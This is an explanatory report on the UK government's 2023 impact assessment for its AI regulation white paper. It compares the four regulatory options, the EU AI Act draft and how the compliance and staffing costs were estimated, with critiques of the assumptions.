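# The UK government's impact assessment for its 2023 AI regulation white paper

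## What the assessment was and how a UK impact assessment works

On 29 March 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper on how the government meant to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). A white paper is a document in which British ministers set out policy for Parliament and the public, often ahead of a law. Her department also produced an 84-page economic appraisal to accompany it, the *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), dated 23 March. Officials compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing, and put money values on some of the costs and benefits.

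The UK had no law written specifically for AI. Companies that built or used it had to follow general laws, such as those on data protection, equality and product safety, and the regulators who enforced those laws dealt with AI as it came up. The white paper kept this arrangement and added five principles for existing regulators to apply within their remits. AI systems should be safe and secure, they should be transparent enough for people to understand their decisions, and they should treat people fairly. Organisations should have clear lines of responsibility for their AI, and people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and obtain a remedy.

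At first the principles would have no statutory force. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," Donelan wrote in the foreword, arguing that a rush to legislate could burden businesses unduly. The department expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to require regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without this duty. Government teams, called the "central functions", would monitor risks, support regulators and evaluate the framework, and there would be no new AI regulator.

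The department described AI systems by two traits, autonomy and adaptability. Autonomy is the ability to take decisions and actions without human intervention, and adaptability is the ability to keep learning and changing with data. The framework was to cover any such system developed, supplied or used in the UK, including systems from abroad.

### What an impact assessment is for

A UK department that wants to regulate business is expected to explain in writing why it should act, then estimate and compare the costs and benefits of a range of options, including alternatives to legislation. The reason for acting is generally a market failure, where buyers and sellers, left alone, reach a poor result. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), the manual for appraisal across government, says the purpose of appraisal is to support decisions with objective analysis. The *Better Regulation Framework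 Interim guidance* (2020), from BEIS, then the business department, set out the detailed procedure for regulation.

An impact assessment summarises its result in three figures. The net present social value is all monetised benefits minus all monetised costs, to everyone, over the whole appraisal period. The business net present value is the same calculation for business alone. The equivalent annual net direct cost to business is the direct part of the business cost, expressed as an equal amount for each year of the period.

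The guidance required much less before a public consultation than after it. At consultation stage, BEIS required only "proportionate analysis", and departments could choose whether to seek an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), the independent body that scrutinises the evidence in impact assessments. At final stage, after a department had revised its plans, a measure with a net direct effect on business above £5m a year normally needed a full assessment and RPC scrutiny. The AI assessment was subject to the lighter requirements because it was a consultation-stage document, even though its preferred option, at £29.7m a year, was almost six times the threshold.

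Stephen Gibson, the RPC's chair, told a UK Parliament committee that consultation-stage assessments tend to be weakest on policy objectives and the set of options, while final-stage ones tend to be weakest on wider impacts and evaluation plans. This is awkward because the choice of options is still open at consultation. The government changed the system in September 2023 so that scrutiny would happen earlier, but under the new *Better Regulation Framework guidance* measures that had already reached consultation stayed under the old rules.

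### The problem as the department framed it

The assessment gave five arguments for government action. The first was information failure, meaning that buyers often cannot see how an AI system works, or even that they are using one. The department cited a survey of 6,000 consumers in six countries in which 34% thought they had used AI, while 84% used a service or device that relied on it. Buyers who lack this information cannot weigh the drawbacks of what they use. The department gave the example of a business that uses too much AI recruitment software because it does not know that the software is biased against certain groups.

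Suppliers have misaligned incentives. The first firm into a new market can take a large share of it, while rigorous testing takes time and money, and customers may not reward it because they cannot judge its quality. Faults then emerge after release. The department cited Amazon, which scrapped an AI recruitment tool that was biased against women.

The assessment's equity argument was about discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants from unlawful discrimination, but if an opaque AI system rejects an applicant, nobody may be able to establish whether the rejection broke the Act. The department cited a survey of technology leaders in the UK and the US, 36% of whom reported harm from AI bias. The harms they listed were legal costs and lost revenue, customers and employees, so the figure is evidence of harm to firms but provides little information about the people who suffered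 the discrimination.

Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The department included among them existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could work in any field requiring human-level intelligence.

The last argument, regulatory failure, concerned existing law. The department counted at least 18 legal frameworks that bear on AI indirectly. Twelve were general, such as consumer and tort law, and six were confined to sectors such as financial services. Together they rested on over 50 pieces of primary legislation. The count drew on legal analysis by the law firm DLA Piper that the government did not publish. Regulators' remits also overlapped, with both the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, claiming to regulate the discriminatory effects of AI.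 On the cover sheet, officials listed regulatory failure among the "market failures", although it is a failure of government, and left out equity. Equity is hard to include in this kind of assessment because a single total in pounds does not show who bears a harm.

The department sorted the resulting damage into three groups, the last two commercial: risks and hidden costs for the public, investment and adoption that never happen, and a loss of international competitiveness. To show that uncertainty held firms back, it used a European survey in which 27% of UK firms named reputational risk as a barrier to adopting AI, against an EU average of 17%. Only 17% of the UK firms named the need for new laws or regulation, against 27% across the EU. The department concluded from this that there was room for better regulation but little demand for a radical overhaul. That conclusion is reasonable for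 firms deciding whether to buy AI, but the survey has less bearing on how much protection the public needs, which was the other part of the problem.

The same emphasis runs through the policy objectives, of which there were three:

- driving growth and prosperity, measured for example by investment in small and medium-sized UK AI firms relative to their foreign counterparts;
- increasing public trust, measured for example by the share of the public who feel positive about AI;
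- strengthening the UK's position as a global leader in AI, measured for example by its place in an international ranking.

The assessment included reducing harm under its public trust objective rather than making it a separate objective. It treated addressing key risks as a way to achieve that objective, and one metric was the proportion of citizens who had experienced harm from AI. The department had not yet agreed targets or dates for any of the metrics.

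### Baseline, discounting and the cost to business

Every figure for Options 1, 2 and 3 measures a difference from the baseline, Option 0, in which the UK makes no AI-specific change. The department assumed that under Option 0 existing UK law would continue, regulators' own incremental steps on AI would have no significant effect, and the EU would adopt its AI Act as drafted in April 2021. UK firms selling AI in the EU would have to comply with that Act whatever the UK did, but the department assumed these firms were a minority and expected few others to follow the EU rules voluntarily. The baseline also included forecasts of growth in AI revenues, investment and adoption. To make the options comparable, the department assumed they would all begin in 2023, though it acknowledged that legislation would take longer.

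The appraisal covered ten years and used the standard discount rate of 3.5% a year. Discounting converts a future sum into its value at a common date. At 3.5%, £100 due in nine years counts as £100 ÷ 1.035⁹, or about £73. *IA Calculator Supplementary information*, the government's current guide to the spreadsheet departments use for these calculations, gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer to have money sooner, and as the economy grows an extra pound is worth less to those who receive it. The department also removed the effect of inflation by stating its totals in 2019 prices, and it gave them as present values for 2020.

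It then divided effects on business into direct and indirect. A direct effect follows immediately and unavoidably from the regulation, with few steps in between, such as the cost of the hours a firm's staff spend reading new guidance. An indirect effect depends on further steps, usually on how other people respond, such as a gain in sales if the public comes to trust AI more.

The distinction between direct and indirect effects is less clear for Option 2, the preferred option, which gives regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles and places no new legal obligation on firms. According to RPC's *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), one sign of a direct effect is that it falls on the businesses subject to the regulation and accountable for compliance. Under Option 2, a firm would change its behaviour because its regulator had become more active. The department still counted the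 expected compliance work as a direct effect of the proposal. This was the cautious choice because it made the preferred option look more expensive on the measure that ministers tracked.

For Option 2 the direct costs to business over ten years had a present value of £255.4m, with no direct benefits to set against them. To turn a present value into an even yearly amount, officials divide it by an annuity factor, as the FCA, the financial services regulator, also does for its own rules. The factor is the present value of £1 a year over the appraisal period. For ten years at 3.5%, with the first year undiscounted, it is

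1 + 1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + … + 1/1.035⁹ ≈ 8.61.

The yearly cost follows:

£255.4m ÷ 8.61 ≈ £29.7m.

The same factor reproduces the published yearly figures for the other options, £18.4m for Option 1 and £834.3m for Option 3.

The assessment also gave Option 2 a Business Impact Target score of £148.4m. A 2015 Act required the government to set a target in each parliament for the total burden of new regulation on business. RPC's *Independent Verification Body Report* (2023) explains that a measure's score was its yearly cost multiplied by five, the assumed length of a parliament in years. Option 2's yearly cost was £29.7m, and the published score was calculated from the unrounded figure. The target for that parliament was no increase in the total burden, but the running total had reached £14.3bn by December 2022, so Option 2 would have added about 1% to it. RPC's *The increase in the cost of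 regulation on business* (2023) says that missing the target appeared to have had little effect on ministers' decisions. The government abolished the target from 29 August 2023, five months after the white paper.

Unlike the business metric, the net present social value includes costs to government and indirect effects. For Option 2 the department counted £35.9m of benefits and £387.0m of costs, which leaves −£351.1m. The cover sheet also gives a business net present value, but the figure is misprinted as "-£2.1.6m" and cannot be read. Subtracting the £255.4m of direct costs from the £35.9m of indirect benefits to business would give about −£219.5m.

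### The department's warning about its own figures

The department wrote that it had included these figures to demonstrate its proposed method, and that some of the assumptions behind them lacked sufficient supporting evidence. It said the potential impacts "can not be accurately estimated at this stage". Consultation was meant to provide better inputs for a final-stage assessment.

It gave six reasons. AI systems differ greatly from one another. They change over time, so little long-run data exists on their effects. The proposed policy had no close precedent in another sector or country. AI is used so widely and in so many ways that no trial or survey could produce results that held across the economy. The sector and people's use of the technology were changing quickly. Finally, existing regulators would implement the regime under the preferred option, so the government did not know how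 they would apply it.

Consultation could fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Firms could report, for instance, what compliance costs them or how many AI systems they run. But consultation could reveal little about how regulators would act, because Option 2 left decisions to them. Evidence from abroad did not fill the gap either, because no country's AI framework was mature enough for anyone to have evaluated it. The department relied instead on stakeholders, expert opinion and, where it judged this appropriate, the EU's analysis of its own draft Act.

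The summary sheets show little sign of this uncertainty. They have boxes for low, high and best estimates of net present social value, but the department left the low and high boxes empty for all three regulatory options. Anyone who read only the front pages would have seen a loss of £351.1m with no range. A sensitivity analysis, which varies some of the assumptions, appears about sixty pages into the document.

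## The four options and what each would have required

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out four options, ranging from no change to a full set of binding rules. It labelled Option 0 "do nothing", Option 1 "do minimum" and Option 3 "do maximum". Its preferred option, Option 2, lies between Options 1 and 3. The table shows what the department proposed under each.

| | Option 0: do nothing | Option 1: voluntary principles | Option 2: duty and central functions (preferred) | Option 3: central AI regulator |
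|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | None | None | A law giving regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles | A law creating the regulator and its rules |
| New duties on regulators | None | None: regulators consider the principles voluntarily | A duty to have due regard to the principles | The new regulator must enforce the new law |
| New duties on businesses | None | None that bind | None that bind, though regulators may expect more as they apply the principles | Binding requirements that depend on the level of risk |
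| New penalties | None | None | None | Fines of up to £26.4m or 6% of global revenue |
| Central functions | None | None | Government teams monitor risks, support regulators and evaluate the framework | The new regulator acts as the central body |

Under Option 0, regulators would continue to handle AI through existing law, and some would do so much better than others. Financial regulators had already published guidance on AI and run sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision. Regulators in some other fields lacked the skills or staff to look for AI risks before harm occurred.

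Option 1 would also have left the law as it was. The government would have published the five principles with guidance and encouraged regulators to apply them as far as their existing powers allowed. The department expected regulators to become more active as a result and assumed they would need some extra staff. Regulators would have coordinated only if they chose to.

Option 2 uses the same principles and adds the duty and the central functions, both in response to criticism. The government's 2022 policy paper had proposed only a small coordination layer. According to the white paper, respondents often wanted much more central coordination, and some regulators, firms and academics wanted further measures to support enforcement.

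Besides the work listed in the table, the central teams would watch for new developments in AI, support sandboxes, educate businesses and the public, and work on compatibility with other countries' rules. To estimate the cost, the department assumed a single central body with 50 staff, although the white paper did not commit the government to creating one.

### How the duty to have due regard would work

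A duty to have due regard requires a regulator to take the principles properly into account when it uses its existing powers, but not to reach a particular result.

The department illustrated this with the fairness principle. A regulator under the duty would have to consider the principle and its guidance, and secure compliance as far as existing law allowed. But if a company supplying an AI system acted in a way that seemed contrary to the principle without breaking any law, the regulator could not punish it, because the principle would not be a legal rule for businesses and the duty would bring no new enforcement powers. If an existing law conflicted with the principle, the law would take precedence.

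In such a case, the regulator could tell the government. One job of the central monitoring team was to find risks that regulators lacked the power to deal with, and ministers could then propose a change in the law. The duty itself would not let regulators or ministers make new rules. A regulator that wanted more power would have to make a separate case for it, with a new impact assessment.

The duty would have more effect on a regulator's priorities. If two possible breaches of the law were otherwise equal, the department expected a regulator to give higher priority to the one that also involved unfair treatment by an AI system. Any penalty would still come from the existing law. The department's example was Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had fined more than £7.5m for breaching data protection law. In a similar case, the ICO would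 consider the AI principles alongside data protection law.

The department thought some firms would follow the principles anyway, to avoid stricter regulation later or to win customers' trust. Both motives are plausible, but they are weakest where a harmful practice is profitable and customers cannot see it. The department had given that kind of case as a reason to intervene.

### Option 3's risk levels and fines

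Option 3 would have created an AI regulator with about 300 staff, roughly the size of the rail regulator and less than a tenth the size of the Financial Conduct Authority. It would have enforced rules copied from the EU's draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Risk level | Systems covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that cause harm by manipulating people subliminally or exploiting vulnerable groups; social scoring by public authorities, meaning ratings of people's trustworthiness; live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Ban |
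| High | Safety components of products such as toys and cars; stand-alone systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as exam scoring | An assessment against minimum requirements before the system goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards |
| Limited | Other systems that interact directly with people | Transparency obligations |
| Minimal | All other systems | A voluntary code of conduct |

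The minimum requirements for high-risk systems were the most demanding part. Suppliers would have to manage risks, use good-quality data, keep technical documentation and activity logs, give users clear information, provide for human oversight, and make their systems robust and secure.

The department listed three levels of fine, converted from euros:

- up to £26.4m or 6% of global revenue for breaking the rules on unacceptable or high-risk systems;
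- up to £17.6m or 4% for breaking any other requirement;
- up to £8.8m or 2% for giving incorrect information.

The EU's top fine was a fixed sum or 6% of global revenue, whichever was higher, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%* (2021). The percentage would therefore set the limit for any company with global revenue above £440m, and a company with revenue of £1bn could face a fine of £60m. The department compared these powers with those of the ICO, which could already fine a company up to £17.5m or 4% of turnover. The ICO had issued £42m in fines in 2020/21, and the department expected a similar level from the new regulator.

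### Why the department used the April 2021 draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft on 21 April 2021, almost two years before the UK assessment. By that November, the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, had revised the draft into a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Council adopted its full negotiating position on 6 December 2022, three and a half months before the date on the UK assessment.

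The Council's version was broadly friendlier to business, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). It added a further test for classifying systems as high-risk. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reported that it also limited the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods. The Council also made some rules stricter. It extended the ban on social scoring to private organisations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

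The department knew that newer versions of the Act existed. It said it used the original because nobody had analysed the later texts as thoroughly and the key components had not changed. The second reason is fair for the four risk levels but weaker for the cost of Option 3, which depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. The Council had changed the test for this. The change might have reduced the cost only slightly, since the lobby group BusinessEurope complained that the Council's high-risk categories were still too wide. But even without a new cost study, the department could have shown how Option 3's cost changed if fewer systems were high-risk. It did warn that changes to the Act might make its estimates for Option 3 out of date.

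### General-purpose AI in the EU texts

The Council also changed how the draft treated general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many possible uses. The Commission had written its draft to "address risks of specific uses of AI" (*Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2021). This approach works well for exam-scoring software, whose purpose is known when it goes on sale. It is harder to apply to a large language model, which one customer might use to summarise articles and another to give medical advice.

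The April 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose AI. The Council added Title IA, which covered general-purpose systems that other companies could build into high-risk ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. A later implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, would specify how the high-risk rules applied to these systems after a detailed impact assessment, rather than the rules applying directly, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explained. So in December 2022 the Council had a legal basis for regulating general-purpose AI but had not settled what its developers would have to do.

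These changes weaken one of the UK department's criticisms of the EU. The department noted that the Commission had proposed the Act before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. It argued that the Act could not deal with the issues ChatGPT raised and was "now very hard to change at this stage of negotiation". The claim that the Act could not deal with those issues was reasonable for the 2021 draft, but the claim that it was hard to change overlooked the title on general-purpose AI that the Council had already added. The EU made further changes before adopting the Act in 2024, and the final text includes penalties for providers of general-purpose AI models (Independent EU AI Act information resource, *Fines/Penalties*).

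Option 3 was the department's "do maximum" option, but because it copied the older draft, it had no rules designed for developers of general-purpose models. The draft would still have covered some uses of such models. A chatbot would have had to meet the transparency obligations, and a company that built a model into a high-risk product would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. But a developer would not have faced extra duties just because its model was unusually capable.

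### The ideas the department discarded

The department described two other ideas that it had dropped before the full comparison. One was a set of minimum requirements for every AI system. The department rejected it because the same requirements would apply whatever the risk, so firms would bear extra costs without any focus on the most serious harms.

The department also considered a system of quality ratings. It thought that no single rating could make sense across all uses of AI, because quality depends on context. A rating might work within one sector, such as finance, or for one technical feature, such as bias, but measuring features such as explainability still posed technical problems. The department did not rule out using ratings as part of a wider framework.

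Both objections are sound against the broadest version of each idea but less persuasive against narrower ones. The department itself suggested what a narrower version of ratings might look like, but it did not include any narrower versions in the comparison.

### The options missing from the list

The comparison also left out the framework that the government was about to launch. Officials costed Option 2 as if all of it, including the duty, would begin in 2023, although the government planned to start without the duty and might never introduce it. The department also did not expect the permanent central functions to be ready at the start, so existing parts of government would carry them out in the meantime. Regulators would begin with voluntary principles and some central support, and this arrangement might become permanent. Option 1 lacked the central support and Option 2 included the duty,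 so neither matched it.

The department had most of the figures it needed to cost this arrangement. It assumed that voluntary principles would increase staff at 61 regulators by 0.2%, that the duty would add another 0.2%, and that help from the central functions would save 0.1%. With an average of 300 staff per regulator, the duty accounts for about 37 of the 105 extra posts in Option 2. The department put the cost of a post at £106,000 a year and added 10% to allow for optimism bias. Without the duty, and with the other assumptions unchanged, the running cost to government in 2023 would fall from £12.2m to about £8.0m.

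Without the duty, businesses would probably have paid less too. The department expected 80% of AI businesses to act under Option 2, against 50% under Option 1, and gave the duty as the reason for the difference. The cost to business should therefore be close to that of Option 1, which was 38% lower than Option 2's. The benefits would also have been smaller, because the department attributed Option 2's larger reduction in harm partly to the duty. Consultees therefore saw estimates for a stronger and more expensive regime than the one that would begin.

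The assessment also did not include a law covering only the most capable AI models. Such a law would have applied to a small number of developers, whereas more than 90% of Option 3's compliance costs in 2023 fell on businesses that adopt AI but do not sell it. It could have been added to any of the other options but could not have replaced them, because it would have left many of the everyday harms in the assessment untouched, including biased recruitment software. The idea had a much lower profile in March 2023 than it did later, when the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, discussed a narrow bill on frontier AI in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

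Third, the assessment did not include a binding regime lighter than the EU's. Options 1 and 2 placed no new legal duties on businesses, while Option 3 imposed all of the EU's. Readers therefore could not tell how much of Option 3's cost came from having binding rules at all and how much came from the EU's particular rules.

### How far the short list can be defended

The department had good reason to keep the list short, because the elements of a regulatory regime can vary independently. Five elements with only two settings each would give 32 combinations. Frontier Economics, a consultancy the government commissioned to study the costs and benefits of AI regulation, observed in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) that the number of possible options was infinite, and compared two scenarios with a baseline.

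The EU draft was also a natural choice for the binding option because it was a real proposal from a major trading partner and came with the most comprehensive public analysis of what AI regulation would cost. An invented UK alternative would have had no such evidence.

That argument would be stronger if the department had held its other options to the same standard. Options 1 and 2 had no published cost studies either. The department estimated their compliance costs by taking 10% of the EU costs for each business, and acknowledged that it had no evidence for that figure. It could have made an equally rough estimate for a lighter set of binding rules.

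Frontier Economics studied two scenarios. One resembled the EU's draft AI Act, with a central AI regulator. In the other, existing regulators would apply binding rules, supported by coordinating functions. Each regulator would decide which uses in its sector were high-risk, firms would assess their own systems, and every AI firm would have to meet some minimum requirements.

For this sector-led regime, Frontier Economics assumed that regulators who knew their industries would identify dangerous systems more precisely, so it halved both the share of firms facing a ban, from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the share with high-risk systems. Compliance cost a small firm £29,759 per high-risk product, compared with £33,906 in the EU-style scenario. But AI firms' total compliance costs were higher, because every firm without high-risk systems had to meet minimum requirements, at £2,884 per product. Compliance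 costs also drove more firms out of the market.

These results support the department's decision to drop minimum requirements for all AI systems. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, in which sector regulators would enforce binding rules for high-risk systems only. With half as many high-risk firms and a slightly lower cost per product, those rules would have cost AI firms less than half as much as the high-risk rules in the EU-style scenario. This estimate assumes that sector regulators would halve the number of high-risk firms, and Frontier Economics had little evidence for that beyond interviews. But it had designed its model so that officials could change the assumptions and test other versions of the two scenarios, and the department was already using the study elsewhere in its assessment.

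## How the costs were calculated

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted two kinds of cost to government and three to business. The table gives the ten-year totals in millions of pounds.

| Cost over ten years (£m) | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: set-up | – | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| Government: running costs | 45.0 | 128.6 | 367.9 |
| Business: familiarisation | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
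| Business: compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Business: lost profit from prohibited systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Total | 203.4 | 387.0 | 7,566.7 |

Compliance makes up just over half of the total under Options 1 and 2, and 88% under Option 3.

Officials labelled these totals as 2020 present values in 2019 prices, but they seem to have skipped the conversion. The one-off set-up and familiarisation costs all fall in 2023, and their figures in the table match the department's calculations for that year in 2023 prices. Discounting them to 2020 should have made them about 10% smaller, before any adjustment for inflation. If this is a mistake, it overstates the totals for all three options by the same proportion.

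### Extra staff for regulators

At £106,000 a post plus 10% for optimism bias, the department arrived at these yearly costs to government:

- Option 1: 61 regulators × 300 staff × 0.2% = 36.6 posts, costing £4.3m;
- Option 2: 61 regulators × 300 staff × 0.3%, plus 50 central posts = 104.9 posts, costing £12.2m;
- Option 3: 300 posts, costing £34.9m.

Option 1 gives each regulator about 0.6 of a post, or one person working on AI three days a week. For new bodies, the department added a set-up cost of half a year's running costs. Setting up comparable bodies had cost between 10% and 100% of a year's running costs. The department assumed that the number of extra posts would grow each year at half the rate of the AI sector. It had not decided who would fund the regime, so businesses might eventually have paid some of this cost.

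The average of 300 staff per regulator looks too low. Frontier Economics listed 2017 staff numbers for nine of the 61 regulators, which together employed 11,217 people. The department's assumption gives all 61 regulators 18,300 staff, which leaves about 136 each for the other 52. Those 52 include the Environment Agency, the Care Quality Commission and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which has tens of thousands of staff. Most tax officials would never deal with AI regulation, but the assumed total is small even without them. This lowers the estimated number of posts, which is calculated as a percentage of staff.

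Frontier Economics' staffing estimates were much higher than the department's. For its sector-led regime, it assumed that each regulator had 500 staff and would need 1.5% more, which gives 458 extra posts in total. It assumed that its central regulator would start with 500 people and grow with the market to 729 by 2023, at about £77m a year. That is more than twice the department's figure for Option 3.

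The estimated cost per employee may also be too low. Frontier Economics calculated an average of £125,791 across the nine regulators, judged this slightly high, and took the midpoint between it and £85,845, the lowest figure for any one regulator. The department adopted the result, which was based on 2017 figures that neither it nor Frontier Economics had adjusted for inflation.

### Time spent reading the rules

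Familiarisation is the time a firm's employees spend reading the new rules and working out what they mean for the business. The department allowed three minutes a page and valued an hour at £36.45, which is a fairly high IT wage of £29.88 plus 22% for costs such as pensions and national insurance. For Options 1 and 2 it assumed a 60-page document:

60 pages × 0.05 hours × £36.45 ≈ £109 per reader.

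The assessment assumes one reader at a small firm, ten at a medium firm and twenty at a large firm. Under Option 3, the cost per reader rises to £197 because the EU's draft Act was 108 pages long. The department halved these costs for AI-adopting businesses, which use AI but don't sell it.

The impact assessment called its cost estimates a minimum because they leave out training and legal advice. They also cover only the firms that the government expected to take action, although a firm normally has to read a rule to know whether it needs to act. If every business that uses AI read the guidance, Option 2's familiarisation cost would be about £46m instead of £5.2m. The £46m figure is an upper limit, since few small firms would read 60 pages of guidance just because their accounting software uses AI.

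### The compliance sum for 2023

For compliance, the department started with the cost of bringing one AI system into line with the EU's draft Act. It put this at £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a system that is not high-risk but interacts with people. It assumed that 8.08% of firms supplied the first kind and 39.02% the second. All other systems cost nothing. The average across all systems is therefore

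(8.08% × £36,981) + (39.02% × £3,305) ≈ £4,278.

Under Options 1 and 2, the department assumed that a firm would spend 10% of this, or about £428 per system.

The impact assessment then estimated the number of AI systems. For 2020, it assumed that small, medium and large AI businesses had 2, 5 and 10 systems respectively, and that AI-adopting businesses had 1, 2 and 3. It projected that AI businesses would have between 3 and 13 by 2023. Working back from the published totals gives averages of 3.37 systems per AI business and 1.046 per AI-adopting business, which are near the low end because most firms are small. The 2023 calculations below use these averages.

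| | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI businesses | 3,388 firms × 80% × 3.37 × £428 ≈ £3.9m | 3,388 firms × 100% × 3.37 × £4,278 ≈ £48.8m |
| AI-adopting businesses | 573,059 firms × 10% × 1.046 × £428 × 50% ≈ £12.8m | 573,059 firms × 40% × 1.046 × £4,278 × 50% ≈ £512.8m |
| Total | £16.7m | £561.6m |

The percentage after each number of firms is the share of those firms that the department expected to take action. The final 50% reflects the department's view that AI matters less to a firm that only uses it.

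AI-adopting businesses bear about 91% of the compliance cost in 2023 under Option 3, and 77% under Option 2. Each one pays much less than an AI business, but there are 169 of them for every AI business.

Option 3 costs about 34 times as much as Option 2 in this calculation. A factor of ten comes from the assumption that firms under Option 2 would spend 10% of the EU cost. The remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from the larger shares of firms that act under Option 3, mainly because the share of AI-adopting businesses that act rises from 10% to 40%.

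The department used the same 10% for Options 1 and 2, even though it thought regulators might scrutinise firms more closely under Option 2. It also thought the central functions could lower firms' costs by keeping regulators consistent, but it had no evidence to estimate the saving.

The figures for AI-adopting businesses may leave out growth in the number of systems per firm. The department said this number would grow over time, but the 2023 average of 1.046 is close to the 2020 average. Applying the roughly 30% growth it used for AI businesses would add about £150m to Option 3's cost for 2023.

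### Where the EU cost per system came from

The cost per system is based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) for the European Commission. Frontier Economics took the study's estimates of working time, extra staff and outside spending, and applied British wages. This gave £33,906 for a high-risk system in a small or medium firm. The same inputs give the department's higher figure if an hour of work costs £36.45 instead of £30.35.

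| Part of the cost of a high-risk system | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff time: 20,582 minutes | £12,504 |
| Additional staff: 0.2 of a full-time post | £13,268 |
| Outside spending: €5,500 | £4,890 |
| Subtotal | £30,662 |
| Subtotal after halving | £15,331 |
| Preparing for a conformity assessment: 150 hours | £5,468 |
| Certification fees: €18,200 | £16,182 |
| Total | £36,981 |

The first three rows are the costs of meeting the minimum requirements for high-risk systems, and a conformity assessment is the check that a system meets them. Renda and colleagues assumed that IT firms would bear only half the cost of the first three rows, because earlier laws such as the EU's data protection regulation had already made them do some of the work. This assumption is reasonable for AI businesses but less convincing for AI-adopting businesses, most of which are not IT firms. The department still applied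 the reduction to AI-adopting businesses, and then halved their total as well.

The £3,305 cost for systems that interact with people is harder to defend. The EU study had no estimate for this duty, so Frontier Economics used 80% of the cost of informing users about a high-risk system. This amounts to about 91 hours of work per system for what the consultancy described as an obligation to disclose that content is machine-generated. Frontier Economics halved the high-risk cost to £2,066 to account for work that firms had already done, but it did not halve the £3,305, so the lighter duty costs more than the heavier one. Halving the £3,305 as well would lower the average cost per system by 15%, to about £3,630.

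The EU study had assumed that 10% of firms would be high-risk but, as the consultancy Frontier Economics pointed out, gave no reasoning for the figure. Frontier made its own estimate from the number of AI firms in each industry. Government officials rated each industry's risk as high, medium or low, and assumed that 40% of AI firms would be high-risk in the high-rated industries, 20% in the medium-rated ones and none in the low-rated ones.

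The method sorts AI firms by their own industry rather than their customers', which is a weakness. Of the 3,741 firms in the data, 2,009 were in information and communication, which officials rated as low-risk, so none of them could count as high-risk even if they sold software for marking exams or screening job applicants. If a tenth of those firms were high-risk, the high-risk share of all firms would rise from 8.1% to 13.5%.

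### Is it right to charge the cost every year?

The department described compliance costs as "both one off and ongoing", but its model counts the full cost per system every year for ten years. The department gives no reason for this in its list of assumptions. Frontier Economics also treated the costs as annual and kept them constant over the decade. The EU study's headline result put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021). That figure does not show whether compliance costs recur, because a firm might make such an investment once or every year.

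A yearly charge makes sense for additional staff, because someone has to oversee a system for as long as it runs. It makes much less sense for the conformity assessment, which accounts for £21,650 of the £36,981 cost. For small and medium firms, Frontier Economics used the estimate for a company that has to set up an entirely new assessment process, which a company does only once. A supplier would have to repeat some of the work whenever it made major changes to a system, but probably not all of it every year.

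Counting the conformity assessment as a yearly cost probably overstates compliance costs by a large amount. If firms paid for it only in a system's first year, the average cost per system in later years would be about £2,530, or 41% lower. The ten-year totals would fall by less, because firms would still have to pay for assessments of new systems. Options 1 and 2 have the same problem on a smaller scale, because their costs are a tenth of the EU figure.

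### Four inputs without evidence

The department rated its confidence in each assumption as green, amber or red. Four of the red-rated assumptions concern costs, and for each one the department wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" in the sources column.

| Input | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the EU compliance cost that a business faces | 10% | 10% | 100% |
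| Share of AI businesses that take action | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of AI-adopting businesses that take action | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Cost to an AI-adopting business, as a share of the cost to an AI business | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All familiarisation and compliance costs depend on at least some of these inputs. These costs total £110.1m under Option 1 (54% of the option's total cost), £207.1m under Option 2 (54%) and £6,697.7m under Option 3 (89%). The department multiplied the inputs together, so an error in one changes the result in proportion. If firms under Option 2 spent 20% of the EU cost instead of 10%, the option's total cost would rise by about half, from £387.0m to £588.9m.

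Some of the inputs are better supported than others. Under Option 3 it is reasonable to assume that all AI businesses would act, because the law would require them to. The 40% for AI-adopting businesses also has some basis, despite the department's label, because it is the share of such firms that said in a government survey that they developed AI in-house. However, the survey's figures by firm size, which Frontier Economics used, give an average closer to 34%. The remaining inputs are guesses about how firms would respond to non-binding rules, and existing data could hardly have shown how they would. The department did test different shares of firms taking action in its sensitivity analysis.

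### Profit lost when systems are banned

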